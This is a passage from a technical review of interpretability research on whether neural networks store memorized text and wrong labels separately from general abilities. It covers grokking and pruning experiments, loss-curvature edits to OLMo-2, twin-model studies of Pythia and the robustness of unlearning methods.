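In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of all sums modulo 97. They gave 35% of the training sums random answers. Without regularization, the network learned nearly all the random answers and still got nearly all the sums it hadn't been trained on right.

A neuron that helps with the rotation method has weights that rise and fall regularly as the input number increases. Doshi and colleagues measured this by splitting each of a neuron's weight vectors into frequencies and computing

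(sum of the fourth powers of the frequency strengths) / (sum of their squares)²

A vector with a single frequency scores 1, and one spread evenly over ten frequencies scores 0.1. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high average scores and one with low.

The researchers then pruned neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network lost the random answers but stayed accurate on new sums and on correctly labeled training sums. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, the network lost its accuracy on new sums but kept the random answers. This is some of the best evidence that memorizing and generalizing can occupy different neurons, because removing either group did little harm to what the other did.

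Strong enough regularization with weight decay or dropout, which disables random neurons during training, left almost no low-scoring neurons. The network then gave the true sums for the mislabeled pairs, so its training accuracy ended near 65%. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their output.

However, the pruning only separates memorization as a whole from the rule. It does not link particular neurons to particular wrong sums. The network's design also favors separation. It has only one hidden layer, so every hidden neuron contributes directly to the output and none receives input from another. A memorizing neuron therefore could not use an intermediate result from the rule, even if that would help.

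### Memories built on the rule

The separation is much less clear in deeper networks, which can reuse intermediate results. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers and an 8-layer one to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. In the addition task, every digit of a wrong answer differed from the true one.

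The addition model learned in the reverse order of grokking. It first gave the true sums even for the mislabeled examples, and began to memorize the wrong ones only after about 5,000 training steps. It kept computing the true sums after that. When Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to mislabeled sums, the model's provisional answer at layer 2 was the true first digit about half the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. By layer 3, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

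Two separate circuits could still produce this if a memory overrode the rule's answer at the end. The questions about people provide a better test. To answer correctly, the model must first work out that Adam's mentor is Drew, and then whom Drew has a crush on. When Du and colleagues removed the information about Drew from the activations, the model also became substantially worse at giving memorized wrong answers, even though it could have linked those questions directly to the wrong names. The effect on correct answers to new questions was larger.

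The comparison may have been too lenient. As a control, the researchers removed a single random direction from the activations, but removing the information about one of many possible names probably takes out several directions, which could account for some of the damage. Their circuit analysis still supports the same conclusion, because the circuit for correct answers appeared to lie almost entirely within the circuit for memorized ones.

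Du and colleagues also found how single neurons in the addition model changed during memorization. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. After the model memorized this wrong answer, the neuron's activation on the problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern on other sums stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, because the network stored the exception through small changes to neurons it already used for addition.

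Replacing the activations of a later MLP layer with those from before memorization removed most of the model's wrong answers, but the model could still add. So even where memories and rules share neurons, the changes that encode a memory can be undone separately, at least when an earlier copy of the network is available.

Depth is one difference between the two studies. Doshi and colleagues also corrupted seven times as large a share of the labels and gave their network each number as a single symbol instead of as digits. A network with very many exceptions to store may be more likely to dedicate neurons to them.

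*Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) also casts doubt on the proposal that MLP layers memorize first and attention then generalizes. Yang trained 12 two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 47 and measured how much each component improved the model's predictions, averaged over every combination of the other components being left intact or replaced by their average activations. In all 12 runs, attention was already contributing more than the MLP layers to predictions on training pairs at the last checkpoint before generalization, by 0.33 bits per example. As the models began to generalize, the embeddings, attention and MLP layers all became more useful on new pairs. Yang concludes that grokking changes how an existing circuit represents numbers and doesn't pass control from one module to another. The method measures how much each component contributes to predictions, not what it stores,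 so the MLP layers may still hold memorized information.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning tasks. Models followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked, and grokking only brought memorized facts into those paths. The models shared parameters, so the result may not hold for ordinary transformers.

### Memories stored as a map

The efficiency argument treats memorization as a lookup table, with a separate cost for each entry. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks often store arbitrary associations in another way. Let Φ(u) be the vector that represents an item u. A lookup table scores the link between u and v as

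Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where the vectors are arbitrary and the matrix W holds a term for each link. In geometric memory, the score is just Φ(u) · Φ(v). The links are in the positions of the vectors, as on a map where connected places are close together.

The researchers trained transformers on networks of up to 50,000 points, in which many separate paths lead out from one center. The models trained on every individual link and, for 75% of the paths, on naming the first point when given the last. On the remaining paths, they did this with up to 100% accuracy. If a model stored the links in a lookup table, it would have to chain together as many as ten of them before producing any output, which should be extremely hard to learn. If it stored them as a map, it would only have to find the first point closest to the last one. The vectors for the two ends of a path were indeed close together, even in models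 trained only on single links.

On small graphs, a lookup table formed within two training steps and the map took about 100, so a slower-forming solution replaced a faster one, as in grokking. But the efficiency argument doesn't explain this case well, because the map appeared even without weight decay and is at most twice as efficient as the table for graphs like these, however many links they have. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the map to a tendency of gradient descent that they can only partly explain.

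Geometric memory also makes the two circuits harder to distinguish. Suppose a network records that A borders B and that B borders C by placing all three close together. Their positions then also imply that A is near C, which was not in any training example. Moving C away to erase its border with B also changes its distance from A, so the memory of one border can't be deleted separately. So far, the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and a passage of text may not have relationships that positions could represent.

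### From small networks to language models

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) says that researchers have recently confirmed grokking in the training of large transformers, not only on toy problems. But late generalization on some part of the data doesn't show that a model has separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. Varma and colleagues expect their general ideas to apply to realistic models, but they don't expect the sudden switch to carry over, because it depends on having one efficient rule, one inefficient lookup table and nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and each may have circuits that form at different speeds.

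The sequence of phases doesn't seem to carry over either. Eichin and colleagues found that by training step 10,000, Pythia-1B's top prediction was already correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences it would end up memorizing. The model's score on a test of basic grammar first leveled off at about the same time, so it was memorizing text while it learned the language, or even before.

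The efficiency argument also doesn't suggest that longer training would clear out verbatim text. A network can drop its table of sums because a rule gives the same answers with smaller weights. No rule produces the exact wording of a newsletter sign-up form, so weight decay doesn't lead the network to replace the memorized text with one. General knowledge of English might let the network store the form with smaller weights, but the memory would then depend on that knowledge and be entangled with it.

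Doshi and colleagues could find the generalizing components by looking for regular waves in the weights because they already knew how a network does modular addition. Nobody has a comparable description of how a network writes English, so repeating their pruning experiment on a language model would require a way to recognize generalizing components without knowing the rule in advance. One proposed method uses loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

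## The view that memorization occupies separate directions in the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used loss curvature to separate memorized content from general ability without first working out what rules a network follows. They think memories are probably spread too widely to locate in particular neurons, but that memories lie along different weight directions from general abilities. A weight direction is a pattern of change across a whole weight matrix, such as raising one weight by 2 for every 1 that another falls. Two directions can be separate even if both involve every neuron in the layer.

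### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Suppose an experimenter moves the weights a small distance t in some direction. Once training has nearly settled, the loss rises by about

½ × c × t²

where c is the curvature in that direction. For a distance of 0.1, a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while a curvature of 1 raises it by only 0.005.

Merullo and colleagues argue that memorized content lies in directions where the loss, averaged over many examples, is flat. Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example tends to be sharply curved, because a slight change to the right weights is enough to lose the example. In their account, averaging reverses the ranking of directions by curvature, so those that are sharp for one memorized example are flat across many.

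If each of 1,000 memorized examples has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along all the others, each of these directions has an average curvature of only 0.1 across the examples. A direction that the network uses for every example, perhaps for grammar, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average of 1, ten times as high. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove the memorized content and keep the grammar.

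This reasoning works only if each memorized text has its own direction and appears rarely. If 50 of the 1,000 examples were copies of one text, that text's direction would average 5 and rank above grammar. The Pythia results of Eichin and colleagues are consistent with this reasoning for sequences that appear only a few times. Frequently repeated sequences probably don't have their own directions, because training on other text erodes them.

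The evidence on the sharpness of individual examples is also less clear in image generators. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how sharply the loss curves as the pixels of a training image change. The average curvature across training images rose as the models began to copy them. But once copying was widespread, an image's own curvature didn't predict how often the model copied it. This evidence is indirect because it concerns changes to the pixels, not the weights.

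### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, and a full description of its curvature has a trillion entries, one for each pair of weights. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), originally a method for speeding up training, replaces that description with two tables of a million entries each. Merullo and colleagues used it to edit the matrices in MLP layers:

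1. Run the model on a sample of its training data, about 20 million tokens for the language model. At each token, record the vector a that enters the matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
2. Average the products of these vectors' entries to get two covariance matrices, A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both. Each eigenvector v of A is an input direction, and its eigenvalue is the average squared size of the activations along it. Each eigenvector u of G is an output direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the loss depends on the output there.
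4. Pair every u with every v. The pair forms a weight direction, uvᵀ, that responds to v in the input by adding u to the output. Its curvature mass is the product of the two eigenvalues.
5. Keep the pairs with the largest masses until they add up to a chosen share of the total, and delete the matrix's components along all the others.

The eigenvalues multiply because a small change of size ε along uvᵀ changes the loss by about ε × (g · u) × (a · v). The curvature is the average of (g · u)² × (a · v)². K-FAC assumes that the two factors vary independently, so it averages their squares separately and multiplies the results. This assumption may be poor for memorized text, where a particular activation and a particular gradient could occur together and almost nowhere else.

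In a 2 × 2 example, G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5.

| | Input direction with eigenvalue 3 | Input direction with eigenvalue 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction with eigenvalue 4 | 12 (kept) | 2 (deleted) |
| Output direction with eigenvalue 1 | 3 (kept) | 0.5 (deleted) |

The total mass is 17.5, and 85% of that is 14.875. The pairs with masses 12 and 3 add up to 15, so an 85% cutoff keeps those two. Both respond to the same input direction, so the edited matrix produces zero output for the other input direction, however strongly the original matrix responded to it.

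Because the edit keeps a fixed share of the total curvature, it also works only if shared directions account for most of that total. In the example with 1,000 memories, the memories have a combined curvature of 100 and the grammar direction has a curvature of 1, so keeping 60% of the total would preserve the grammar direction and 596 of the memories. If there were 1,000 shared directions like the one for grammar, the total would be 1,100, and keeping 60% would preserve 660 of those directions and no memories.

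Memorized text may also look flat simply because the model is usually confident about text it can recite. Merullo and colleagues calculated the gradients for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. If the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them probability p, the contribution to the curvature is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Memorized text would therefore add little to the average curvature even if every memory used the same directions.

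### Less recitation in language models

Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorized text activates different directions from ordinary text in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. At layer 22, activations along the half of the input directions with the least curvature were 23% higher on memorized text than on ordinary text. Activations along the 10% with the most curvature were 26% higher on ordinary text. Both kinds of text activate both groups of directions, so these are differences of degree.

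They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. One test used passages from the training data, with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. Another required the model to produce the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations.

The table compares the curvature edit with two others and gives the share of texts that each model recited exactly. Given a list of texts to forget, BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off. The other edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into components ordered by strength, then deletes the weakest. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty on ordinary text, and a perplexity of 19 is equivalent to choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

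| Model and edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| OLMo-2 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| OLMo-2 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| OLMo-2 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
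| OLMo-2 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

The quotations are the more informative test because none of the edits targeted them. BalancedSubnet left most of them intact, while the curvature edit removed most. This suggests that different memories share something that an editing method can find without a list of texts to forget.

In the sample outputs, the edited 7B model still correctly continued the preamble to the US Constitution and a verse from the Gospel of Matthew, as one would expect if frequent repetition helps a text survive the edit. But it could no longer finish the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which is also very common.

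The edit still depended on knowing some of the text the model had memorized. Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and chose the ones where the edit worked best, which they could judge only by testing whether the model still recited memorized text. According to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where they work, they also used known memorized examples to decide how much to delete. They hope statistics from the data alone could eventually replace this step.

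General damage to the model may explain part of the drop in recitation. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means the typical probability of a correct token fell by about a sixth. The head pruning in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* also prevented much recitation, without any search for flat directions. Deleting random directions until perplexity rose by the same amount would be a useful control, but the comparison doesn't include it.

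### Recovering true labels in a vision transformer

General damage to the network can't explain the results for images. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, with 10% of the labels wrong, then edited the MLP matrices in its first and last layers. The edit reduced the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network gave the true labels for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, up from 10.5%, without being retrained on them. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

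The same network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. (The paper also gives the starting accuracy as 68.7%, which would make the recovery closer to a third.) This is the best evidence that memories and general ability lie in different directions, because deleting the flat directions improved general ability.

The degree of separation may depend on training. In vision transformers trained identically except for weight decay, stronger decay generally made the activations of memorized and ordinary images differ more between sharp and flat directions.

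### Singular values do nearly as well

SVD looks only at the weights. It writes a matrix as

s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each singular value s is the strength of the matrix's response to the input direction v. Unlike K-FAC, it takes no account of which inputs occur in practice or how much the loss depends on the response. Even so, it matched the curvature edit in the 7B model while changing only one layer. The curvature edit was clearly better on quotations in the 1B model. It also had an advantage in the vision transformer, where SVD removed just as many wrong labels but recovered only 58.9% of the true ones and raised accuracy on new images to just 67.8%.

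Merullo and colleagues suggest that the rankings by singular value and by curvature may partly coincide, because training could make a matrix respond most strongly to the input directions in which activations are largest. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, SVD is a substitute for curvature that takes less computation. If not, SVD's success suggests that deleting many weakly used components by almost any criterion stops recitation, and the 7B results provide little evidence about curvature in particular.

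Deleting directions with small singular values can harm a model. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into token scores. Deleting the 20% of its directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than deleting random directions did. Choosing the 20% with a curvature measure instead raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than random deletion did. At least in that matrix, curvature was therefore the better guide to which directions the model could do without. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) cites other evidence that small singular values matter, and says that earlier studies of facts in MLP layers don't establish which range of singular values holds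 those facts.

### Exact curvature in small networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues tested the idea in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026). They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and calculated the curvature of each layer exactly instead of using K-FAC. One version of the training data also contained 500 images of random noise with random labels. In another version, 10% of the real photographs had wrong labels. They then kept only the most sharply curved directions in one layer at a time.

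Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer was enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, but gave less than 30% accuracy on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cutoff could separate the two.

For memorized wrong labels, the result depended on which images the researchers used to calculate the curvature. When they used only correctly labeled images, keeping the sharpest directions in a late convolutional layer preserved general accuracy better than it preserved the wrong labels. Including the mislabeled images weakened this separation, and it failed when they edited all the layers together. An experimenter may therefore need to know in advance which examples are mislabeled. This may be less of a problem for language models if memorized passages make up only a small part of the text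 used to calculate the curvature.

Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributed to the curvature in every direction of the first layer. Noise images contributed mostly to the flat directions, as Merullo and colleagues would predict, but mislabeled photographs did not. Their contributions were spread from the sharpest directions to the flattest in the same proportions as those of correctly labeled photographs. A likely reason is that a frog labeled "truck" still looks like a frog, so the network processes it with the same directions it uses for other frogs, whereas a noise image has little in common with any photograph.

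Another experiment tested whether each memory has its own directions. For one image at a time, the researchers deleted the nine directions that most affected the network's output for that image. Deleting the directions for a mislabeled photograph left accuracy on all the mislabeled photographs at 99.8%, so one wrong label could be disturbed without affecting many others. Deleting those for a noise image lowered accuracy on the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The noise images evidently share directions, which contradicts the assumption that each memory has its own.

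The clearest support came from a small transformer that had to infer a hidden rule of the form y = w · x. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed the rule, and the model had to predict the last output. Early in training it could work out w for new rules, but later it memorized the limited set of rules in its training data and did worse on new ones. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the MLP layer of the second block recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorized ones. The same edit to any other layer reduced performance on both new and memorized rules.

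Bernstein and colleagues used a simple linear model to work out when such an edit helps. Each of n examples has r useful features and d random numbers that identify the example but have no connection with the correct answer, like a barcode. When some training labels are wrong, the model uses the barcodes to fit them. Deleting the barcode weights lowers the error on new examples by

(total variance of the label noise) × d / (n − r − d − 1)

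With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode numbers, the reduction is about 11% of the noise variance. But curvature can distinguish the barcodes from the useful features only if the useful features vary enough. Each barcode number has a variance of 1, and in this example any useful feature with a variance below about 1.32 gets mixed up with them. When that happens, deleting the flat directions removes useful features along with the memories.

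### From recitation to reasoning

Something like this may have happened to arithmetic in OLMo-2 7B. Merullo and colleagues compared the edited model's scores on a range of tasks with those of the original.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
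| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Results on some individual tests fall outside these ranges. Scores fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. Scores on evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but calculated it as 220 instead of 260.

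Merullo and colleagues think the pattern arises because arithmetic and factual recall rely on narrowly used weight directions. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may need specialized directions to calculate precisely. As evidence, they report that in the layers they edited, arithmetic problems activated the flat directions relatively strongly, and questions answered from a supplied text activated them much less. These differences matched how much the edit harmed each task. Facts showed a similar pattern. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

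Arithmetic might be easy to damage, since one wrong digit makes an answer wrong. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a layer also harms basic arithmetic, even when the model only has to produce the first token of the answer. Removing a layer doesn't target flat directions, so a loss of arithmetic isn't by itself a sign that an edit has removed memorized content.

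The comparison with BalancedSubnet suggests that fragility is not the full explanation. The original model scored 67.5% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. BalancedSubnet lowered the score to 61.0%, while the curvature edit lowered it to 44.7%, even though BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more. So arithmetic in this model seems to depend on the directions the curvature edit deleted.

The model could still have been using a general rule for arithmetic. Suppose a general rule for addition has a curvature of 10 on the 1% of examples that contain sums and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.1, the same as for the memorized examples above. The rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found is a general rule of this kind, and a language model would have little use for it outside arithmetic. Low average curvature shows that a direction matters for few examples or only slightly, and either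 can be true of a general rule. Merullo and colleagues accept that some of the directions they deleted could hold precise, sophisticated structure instead of memories.

Flat directions can hold general skills if training puts them there. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature on 256 samples of general text, then trained language models on mathematics and programming while restricting every weight change to flat directions. The models learned these skills about as well as with other training methods and lost less of their existing knowledge. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) wrote new facts into flat directions and reduced other abilities by less than 1% on average. Both results show that flat directions are a convenient place to make changes, but they don't show that ordinary training stores memories there.

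Testing a model on sums it has never seen could help distinguish a memorized answer from a rarely used rule. If the model could solve them before the edit but not afterward, it must have lost part of a rule. SimpleMath, one of the tests Merullo and colleagues used, doesn't allow this distinction because it consists of two-digit additions and subtractions. There are only 8,100 ways to add two such numbers, so the model could have seen all of them in training.

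## The view that memorized text is entangled with general language ability

An edit that stops a model from reciting memorized text might also harm its other abilities, because recitation and those abilities use the same parts of the model. On this view, a language model recites natural text largely with the machinery it uses to write any text, and there is no separate store of memorized text to remove. For example, the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* ends "perfectly normal, thank you very much". After "thank you very", "much" is the most likely next word in general English. A model that recites the sentence may therefore need to remember only its less predictable words, and deleting whatever produces "much" would also damage its ordinary English.

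The best-known argument for this view is in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024). Huang and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed in little except whether they had seen certain passages.

### Twin models

Huang and colleagues took saved checkpoints of Pythia and continued training each one on the original data in two separate runs. In one run, they replaced some of the training examples with new passages at regular intervals, while the control run never included these passages. They used 100 passages of 256 tokens, published after Pythia's training data ended, and made a copy of each with its tokens shuffled. To measure memorization, they prompted the model with 8 to 64 tokens of a passage and recorded the longest continuation that matched the passage exactly.

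They first asked whether a model can memorize a text after seeing it once. Of the memorized sequences they sampled from Pythia 6.9B, 94% appeared at least once in every 5 million training examples, or at least about 20 times in the whole dataset. The researchers read the remaining 6%. Just over half followed a template, and most of the others were variants of more common texts or continued an obvious pattern, such as a numbered list. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it. Exact-match counts miss near copies, which casts some doubt on the sequences that Eichin and colleagues call "recollected", which appear five times or fewer.

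In a direct test, the researchers inserted a passage into the training data once and followed the model for 200 training steps. With 128 examples per batch, Pythia 6.9B never reproduced more than about 12 tokens of a passage on average, or 5 of a shuffled one. Larger batches weakened this memorization, and Pythia was originally trained with 1,024 examples per batch.

Later checkpoints, which predict ordinary text better, memorized longer stretches after the same number of appearances. A better model probably has less left to learn about each passage. If it already gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 1/4, it lacks 2 bits per token, or 100 bits in total. A weaker model that gives each token a probability of 1/16 lacks 200 bits.

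Shuffled passages were usually harder to memorize, as one would expect if knowledge of English helps. But later checkpoints also memorized longer stretches of shuffled text, which knowledge of English does little to predict. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on sequences such as web addresses and digits of pi may teach models a general way to store arbitrary text. Such a mechanism would be closer to a dedicated memory than the rest of their argument implies. Model quality also can't be the only factor, since Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training.

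### Recited words that don't depend on the prompt

Huang and colleagues then tested which recited tokens depend on the prompt that triggers them. They replaced the residual stream, at one prompt token and one layer at a time, with values from a random text. If the next recited token changed, it depended on the values they had replaced.

Some tokens stayed the same wherever the researchers intervened, and these became more common as the recitation went on. They often depended on nearby grammar rather than on the prompt, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one. Tokens that did depend on the prompt mostly relied on activations in the middle layers, which the researchers think represent meaning more than exact wording. The researchers concluded that a model may remember only some of the tokens and fill in the rest as it would in any text.

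The test can't fully support this conclusion. When the model recites the tenth token, it can also use the nine it has already recited, which the researchers didn't alter. A token that no longer depends on the original prompt may therefore still come from memory, triggered by the recited words. Changing one prompt token at a time also misses the prompt's influence if several of its words each identify the passage, because the unchanged words act as backups, as in the earlier two-neuron toy network.

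Altered prompts give clearer evidence that recitation doesn't require an exact string of words. Pythia 6.9B still finished the *Harry Potter* sentence correctly when the prompt named the couple Slytherin and put them at number twenty-one. When the prompt named them Kingsley, the model generated text about a baby boy instead. Wording closer to the original didn't always help. "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive" led to the memorized ending, but a version with the closer wording "of number four" did not. Replacing words with similar ones preserved the recitation more often than replacing them with random ones, so meaning seems to matter.

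### Moving a memory into a model that lacks it

The twin models also allow a test of how much machinery recitation shares with ordinary writing. Huang and colleagues copied activations from the model that had memorized a passage into the control model, then checked whether the control model produced the next memorized token. For each MLP layer, they compared three versions:

1. The control model's MLP works on its own input.
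2. The control model's MLP works on the input from the memorizing model.
3. The memorizing model's MLP output replaces the control model's.

In all three, they also copied the other activations that enter the residual stream at that layer. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of memorized tokens that the control model produces in each version, the reuse score is

R = (p₂ − p₁) / (p₃ − p₁)

For example, if the shares were 10%, 30% and 50%, R would be 0.5, meaning that the control model's MLP can do half of what the memorizing model's MLP does. The researchers calculated a similar score for attention.

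The control model predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens on its own. For the others, R was above 0.5 in most layers, so weights that had never been trained on the passage could support much of the recitation. R was only about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store memorized information, which fits the other evidence pointing to the lower layers.

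A passage could be stored in a small part of the network and still produce high reuse scores. If layer 1 held the entire passage, ordinary higher layers could score highly because their input, copied from the memorizing model, would already contain what layer 1 had retrieved. The twin models also differ almost only in the passages they saw, so any memory of those passages must lie in the difference between their weights. Restoring the control model's weights would erase the passages and leave general ability intact. The claim that matters in practice is therefore the narrower one that nobody without the control model can find a small part of the weights to remove.

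None of these transplants made the control model produce more than a token or two of the memorized passage. The prompt's activations evidently don't contain the whole passage, so the memorizing model's weights must supply more of it at each step.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues froze the attention heads and trained only the MLP layers. When a passage appeared once every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized about 40 tokens on average, 80% as many as when all its weights were trained. The same model couldn't memorize passages that appeared only once every 50,000 examples. The experiment suggests that, with enough repetition, attention learned from ordinary text is mostly good enough for recitation, while the MLP layers have to change.

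### Text that returns when the prompt changes

If many prompts can trigger the same passage, an edit that blocks one of them may not block the others. To test this, Huang and colleagues applied three methods for removing memorized text to GPT-Neo 125M. Gradient ascent trains the model to make a passage less likely. Sparse fine-tuning, the method from Stoehr and colleagues, changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning, from Chang and colleagues, switches off 0.1% of the neurons.

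The researchers then tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Some left out the beginning of the prompt, some added up to 20 tokens of the suffix, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens that matched the memorized text under the most successful altered prompt for each passage.

| Removal method | Original prompt | Shorter or longer prompt | Prompt with a similar word |
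|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two fine-tuning methods, altered prompts raised the share of passages the model recited in full from 22% to 56%. Pruning was more robust to these prompts, but the pruned model often wrote repetitive text. Given the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, it soon began repeating a saying about travel. When the prompt included more of the sonnet, it finished the poem correctly.

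Taking the best of many prompts makes some increase likely by chance, but chance can't easily explain one example. After gradient ascent, the model could no longer continue a long string of hexadecimal digits, yet when the researchers removed a few characters from the start of the prompt, it produced the rest of the string perfectly. Knowledge of English couldn't have reconstructed that string, so the weights must still have held it. But the same result could occur if the string were stored separately from general language ability and several different prompts could trigger it. These tests are therefore better evidence of incomplete removal than of entanglement.

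### Stories and random strings

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared how hard it is to remove natural and random text. They trained language models with 344 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. One training set contained 100 of the stories repeated 128 times each. The other contained 100 stories, each with a canary (a random string of tokens) attached, also repeated 128 times each. Both sets also contained 20,000 stories that appeared once.

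They used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text, then switched off the highest-ranked neurons in every layer. Integrated gradients, which resembles the score for knowledge neurons, removed the canaries effectively and did little damage to the model's predictions on new stories. It was less effective on repeated stories and did more damage. The other method, pruning, removed neither kind of text well, and it also did more damage when the target was a story.

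Part of this contrast may arise because Ghosal and colleagues measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the memorized text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that has completely forgotten a random canary string has a loss of about 10.8 per token. The loss on a forgotten story should rise only to the level of a new story, which is much lower. The loss on a canary can therefore rise much further before the edit has to damage anything else.

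Models trained without the repeated stories did worse on new stories, so some of the damage may come from losing what the model learned from the repeated ones. The repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 training examples, a far larger share than any passage would have in the training data of a large language model.

### Why training might prefer an entangled memory

Ghosal and colleagues also proved a theorem about when training will not produce a fully separate memory. It concerns a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions, whose output is a matrix W times the input. Each input has a semantic part, made of features useful for general predictions, and a part that works like a barcode. The memorized example's barcode doesn't overlap with any other, so the network could store the memory separately as

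W = W* + Δnᵀ

Here W* is the smallest solution that fits all the other examples, n is the barcode, and Δ is the change in output needed to memorize the example. Deleting the second term would erase the memory without changing any other output.

The proof uses an earlier result that training a network like this, from a particular starting point and in infinitely small steps, leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the memorized input is (1, 1), with a semantic feature first and a barcode second, and the correct output is 1. Weights of (0, 1) store the memory entirely in the barcode weight, and their squares add up to 1. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give the same output, but their squares add up to only 0.5, so training leads to these weights, which put half of the memory in the semantic weight.

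The theorem assumes that the loss is squared error, that W* uses only semantic features and has small weights, and that Δ is longer than 1 and perpendicular to every output W* can produce. It also assumes that an entangled solution with small enough weights can fit all the training examples, which isn't always true. Suppose the toy network must also output 0 for an ordinary example, (1, 0). The semantic weight must then be 0, so the only solution is (0, 1), the fully separate memory. Training can favor an entangled solution only if the other examples leave the semantic weights free to change.

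No one knows how much freedom the training data leaves in a real language model. The theorem also rules out only complete separation, and in the first toy example half of the memory is still in the barcode weight. In another linear model with barcodes, by Bernstein and colleagues, deleting the barcode weights improved predictions. A two-layer linear model can show that training doesn't always separate memories from general features, but it can't support the broader suggestion by Ghosal and colleagues that entanglement is inherent to current training methods.

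### Wrong labels and random strings as stand-ins

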